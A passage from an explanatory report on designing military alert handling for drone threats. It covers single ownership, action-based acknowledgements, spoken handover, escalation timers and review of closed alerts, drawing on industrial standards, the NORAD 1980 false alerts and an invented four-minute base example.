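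British guidance also limits how much a plant may rely on a person answering an alarm. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires extra documentation, training and testing when an alarm protects against a major accident. If the plant relies on the alarm and operator to reduce a risk more than tenfold, the alarm and operator together must also meet the standard for engineered safety systems. A tenfold reduction means that they fail one time in ten when needed. A base that relies on one private, one phone and one captain should not assume a much lower failure rate unless it has tested them.

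The standards are based on long industrial experience, but that does not prove that a unit adopting them would lose fewer alerts. Chemical plants also do not face an enemy trying to make a dangerous event look normal.

### Six designs and their evidence

The designs below can work together, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Design | Measured results | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| One named owner | Indirect, from hospitals and laboratories | Inquiries that found unclear roles |
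| Acknowledgement that states an action | None for the design itself | Industrial alarm standards |
| Spoken handover | Fewer errors in hospitals, in studies without random assignment | Missile-warning procedures |
| Wide authority to order cover | None | Inquiries and missile-warning practice |
| Escalation on a timer | None | Rules for ships' bridges |
| Review of closed alerts | None for the design itself | Missile-warning procedures and industrial standards |

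#### One named owner

Each alert should have one owner, a post on the watch bill, and other people can receive it for information only. The owner keeps the alert until someone else accepts it or the owner closes it with a reason. This makes clear who should act, but the system then depends on one person, so the order must name a deputy. Colleagues may also stop looking once an alert belongs to somebody else, so the order should let anyone who sees a threat report it, while holding only the owner to account for following it up.

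The conditions in which the watch works need an owner as well. The UK armed forces have duty holders, named officers who answer personally for risk to life in the activities they command. The Ministry of Defence introduced them in military aviation after Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry into the loss of an aircraft over Afghanistan with 14 people aboard. Aviation has three levels, from a local commander to the head of a service. A duty holder who cannot reduce a risk to a tolerable level must refer it upward or stop the activity. (British civil regulators use the same term for the company that runs a hazardous site.)

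In the invented night-shift example, a duty holder would be accountable for having only one captain who could sound the alarm, though not for responding to the 2:10 alert itself. The duty-holder system grew out of accident prevention, so it would need some adaptation to cover enemy drones. A commander can stop a training flight that is too dangerous, but may have no power to withdraw from a base under threat. The commander's duty would then be to refer the risk to someone who has that power and to keep a record of the answer. The record matters because a superior may refuse, as happened when NORAD requested a test computer.

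#### Acknowledgement that states an action

An ordinary acknowledgement button lets a watchstander silence an alert without deciding anything. A better design offers a few choices, such as "sounding the alarm", "checking the camera", "passing to the captain" or "closing as a friendly flight". If the watchstander chooses to check, the alert reappears after a set time with a prompt to enter the result.

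In the last 10.7 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, about one every two seconds. At times that morning they did nothing but acknowledge alarms, according to the official report quoted in Yokogawa's *Too Much Information*. Asking them to choose an action for every alarm would have made things worse.

This design therefore works only if alarms are fairly rare. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an industry guide that recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. At the South Korean border outposts in 2020, false alarms alone came at more than twice that rate. Busy crews may also choose the quickest answer, whether or not it is true.

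#### Spoken handover

In a spoken handover, the owner tells the next person what the alert is, what is still unknown and what that person must do, and the next person repeats it back. Repeating it helps catch misunderstandings. Over Iraq in 1994, the leader took his wingman's "tally two" as agreement because he did not ask what it meant.

The veterans' hospital result on spoken messages favours this design, but a study of shift changes provides stronger evidence. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) reports on training junior doctors in nine children's hospital programmes to hand over patients in a fixed order, with a summary by the person taking over. Medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable injuries by 30 percent. Speech may explain only part of the improvement, because the study compared the same hospitals before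 and after the training, without a control group, and the programme also included written handover sheets.

Missile-warning crews have a similar rule for leaving a conference. Under the 2011 instruction, a main recipient who needed to drop out had to say so, which also confirmed that they had all the information they needed. Without that announcement, the crew could not tell whether the recipient had finished or the line had failed.

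Talking takes up two people at once, so crews should save it for serious alerts and for any alert still open at a change of shift. Units should also keep a written or recorded version of these conversations so that an inquiry can examine them later.

#### Wide authority to order cover, narrow authority to fire

Many people on a base can safely have the power to order others under cover, and the confusion at Tower 22 suggests they should, but few should have the power to fire. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command similarly allowed a duty controller to start the bombers' engines on doubtful evidence, but not to send them to attack. Hart and Goldwater defended the engine starts as prudent, since the bombers would have had only minutes to escape an attack.

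It makes sense to let many people order a protective step only if the step is easy to reverse and does not look like preparation for an attack. Sending soldiers to bunkers easily meets both conditions. Starting bombers' engines meets them less well, and reporters in 1980 asked whether the Soviet Union might see an American alert and raise its own. A US official hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones but gave no assurance.

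#### Escalation on a timer

An escalation timer should start when the alert appears and stop when the owner acts on it, not when someone silences it. If the timer runs out, the alert should go to someone who still has time to act, who may not be the next person up the chain of command.

### A base with four minutes

Suppose the radar on the invented base detects a drone 240 seconds before impact. Drills have shown that a broadcast takes 20 seconds to reach everyone and that people then need 120 seconds to get under cover. All the figures are invented.

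| Seconds after detection | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Acknowledge the alert | Private |
| 10–40 | Assess it and call the captain | Private |
| 40–60 | Decide | Captain |
| 60–80 | Broadcast the warning | Private |
| 80–200 | Take cover | Everyone |
| 200–240 | Spare time | |

The latest moment for starting the broadcast comes from working backwards. If *T* is the warning time, *b* the time for the broadcast and *k* the time people need to take cover, the broadcast must start no later than

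*T* − *b* − *k* = 240 − 20 − 120 = 100 seconds

after detection.

Suppose the captain does not answer. A conventional timer would run out at 60 seconds and call the colonel, who is asleep. If the colonel needs 20 seconds to pick up the phone, 30 to understand the situation and 10 to decide, the order comes at 120 seconds. People reach cover at 260 seconds, 20 seconds after the drone has hit.

At 60 seconds, the timer should therefore pass the authority to sound the alarm from the captain to the private, rather than to the colonel. The private already has the alert open and has assessed it. Everyone is then under cover by 200 seconds, as planned. The private phones the colonel after starting the broadcast. The colonel or another qualified officer must still decide whether to use weapons.

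The private may also not respond to the alert. If nobody acknowledges it within 10 seconds, it could go to a second console. If nobody has closed it by 60 seconds, the software could sound the alarm itself. That would be reasonable for an unidentified object heading for the barracks, but not for every bird the radar picks up.

The timetable depends heavily on how fast people can move. If sleeping soldiers need 180 seconds instead of 120, the broadcast must start within 40 seconds, just as the private finishes the assessment. That leaves no time for the captain's 20 seconds, so the private should sound the alarm first and let the captain call it off. If the radar gives only 150 seconds' warning and people need 120, the broadcast must start within 10 seconds, and only an automatic alarm is likely to be fast enough. A commander who wants to keep the captain's decision would have to buy a radar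 with a longer range or put the bunkers closer to the beds.

A bypass will cause some unnecessary alarms, because a captain who has not responded may be studying good evidence that the object is harmless. The captain can prevent such an alarm by saying so before the timer runs out. A captain who knows about the bypass may also rely on it instead of deciding. This diffusion of responsibility would do less harm than usual, because the warning would still go out on time.

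#### When the timer floods the commander

Timers work badly when many alerts arrive together. Suppose that 60 radar tracks appear within five minutes and each takes 15 seconds to assess. One watchstander can assess 20 of them in those five minutes. If each track has its own timer, the other 40 soon go to the commander, who cannot assess them any faster and now has less time to direct the defence.

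Software can reduce the number of alerts by grouping tracks that arrive together, so that a swarm of drones produces a single call. Because grouping may hide a drone that arrives with a flock of birds under an alert labelled "birds", each group should keep the rating of its most threatening member. The unit can also escalate only the alerts that need a decision from the next person.

An escalation timer that is too short can flood the commander with calls even on a quiet night. If a captain needs more than 20 seconds for half of the night's 40 alerts, a 20-second timer sends 20 of them to the commander. A commander who receives 20 needless calls a night will learn to ignore them, so the alarm fatigue will have moved from the captain to the commander. The unit can check whether the timer is too short by counting how many escalated alerts needed the commander.

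### Reviewing closed alerts

Wrongly closing an alert usually causes no harm, so a unit that looks only at disasters learns about bad decisions late. In a regular review, someone who was not on watch picks a random sample of closed alerts and compares the log with the recordings.

Suppose that watchstanders at a base wrongly close 2 percent of alerts. If a reviewer checks 50 a month, the chance of finding at least one mistake is

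1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Checking 50 alerts a month at three minutes each takes two and a half hours. Checking 100 takes five hours and, if the error rate is 2 percent, raises the chance of finding at least one error to about 87 percent. If the reviewer checks 100 alerts and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could easily be 2 or 3 percent.

The reviewer should examine a random sample of alerts, plus every alert that escalated or that nobody answered. The results should go to the watch crew and to whoever owns the threshold. Crews will record their doubts honestly only if they expect a just culture, in which people aren't punished for honest mistakes. A review can also become a formality, particularly if the reviewer works for the officer whose decisions are being reviewed. Reviewing alerts also can't reveal threats that never produced one.

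Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen estimated that such errors occurred two or three times a year, but without records nobody could have noticed an increase or a pattern. A minor false alert on 28 May 1980 came six days before the one that sent bomber crews to their aircraft on 3 June. With monthly reviews, NORAD might not have examined the first alert before the second occurred, so a unit should examine any new kind of false alert the next day.
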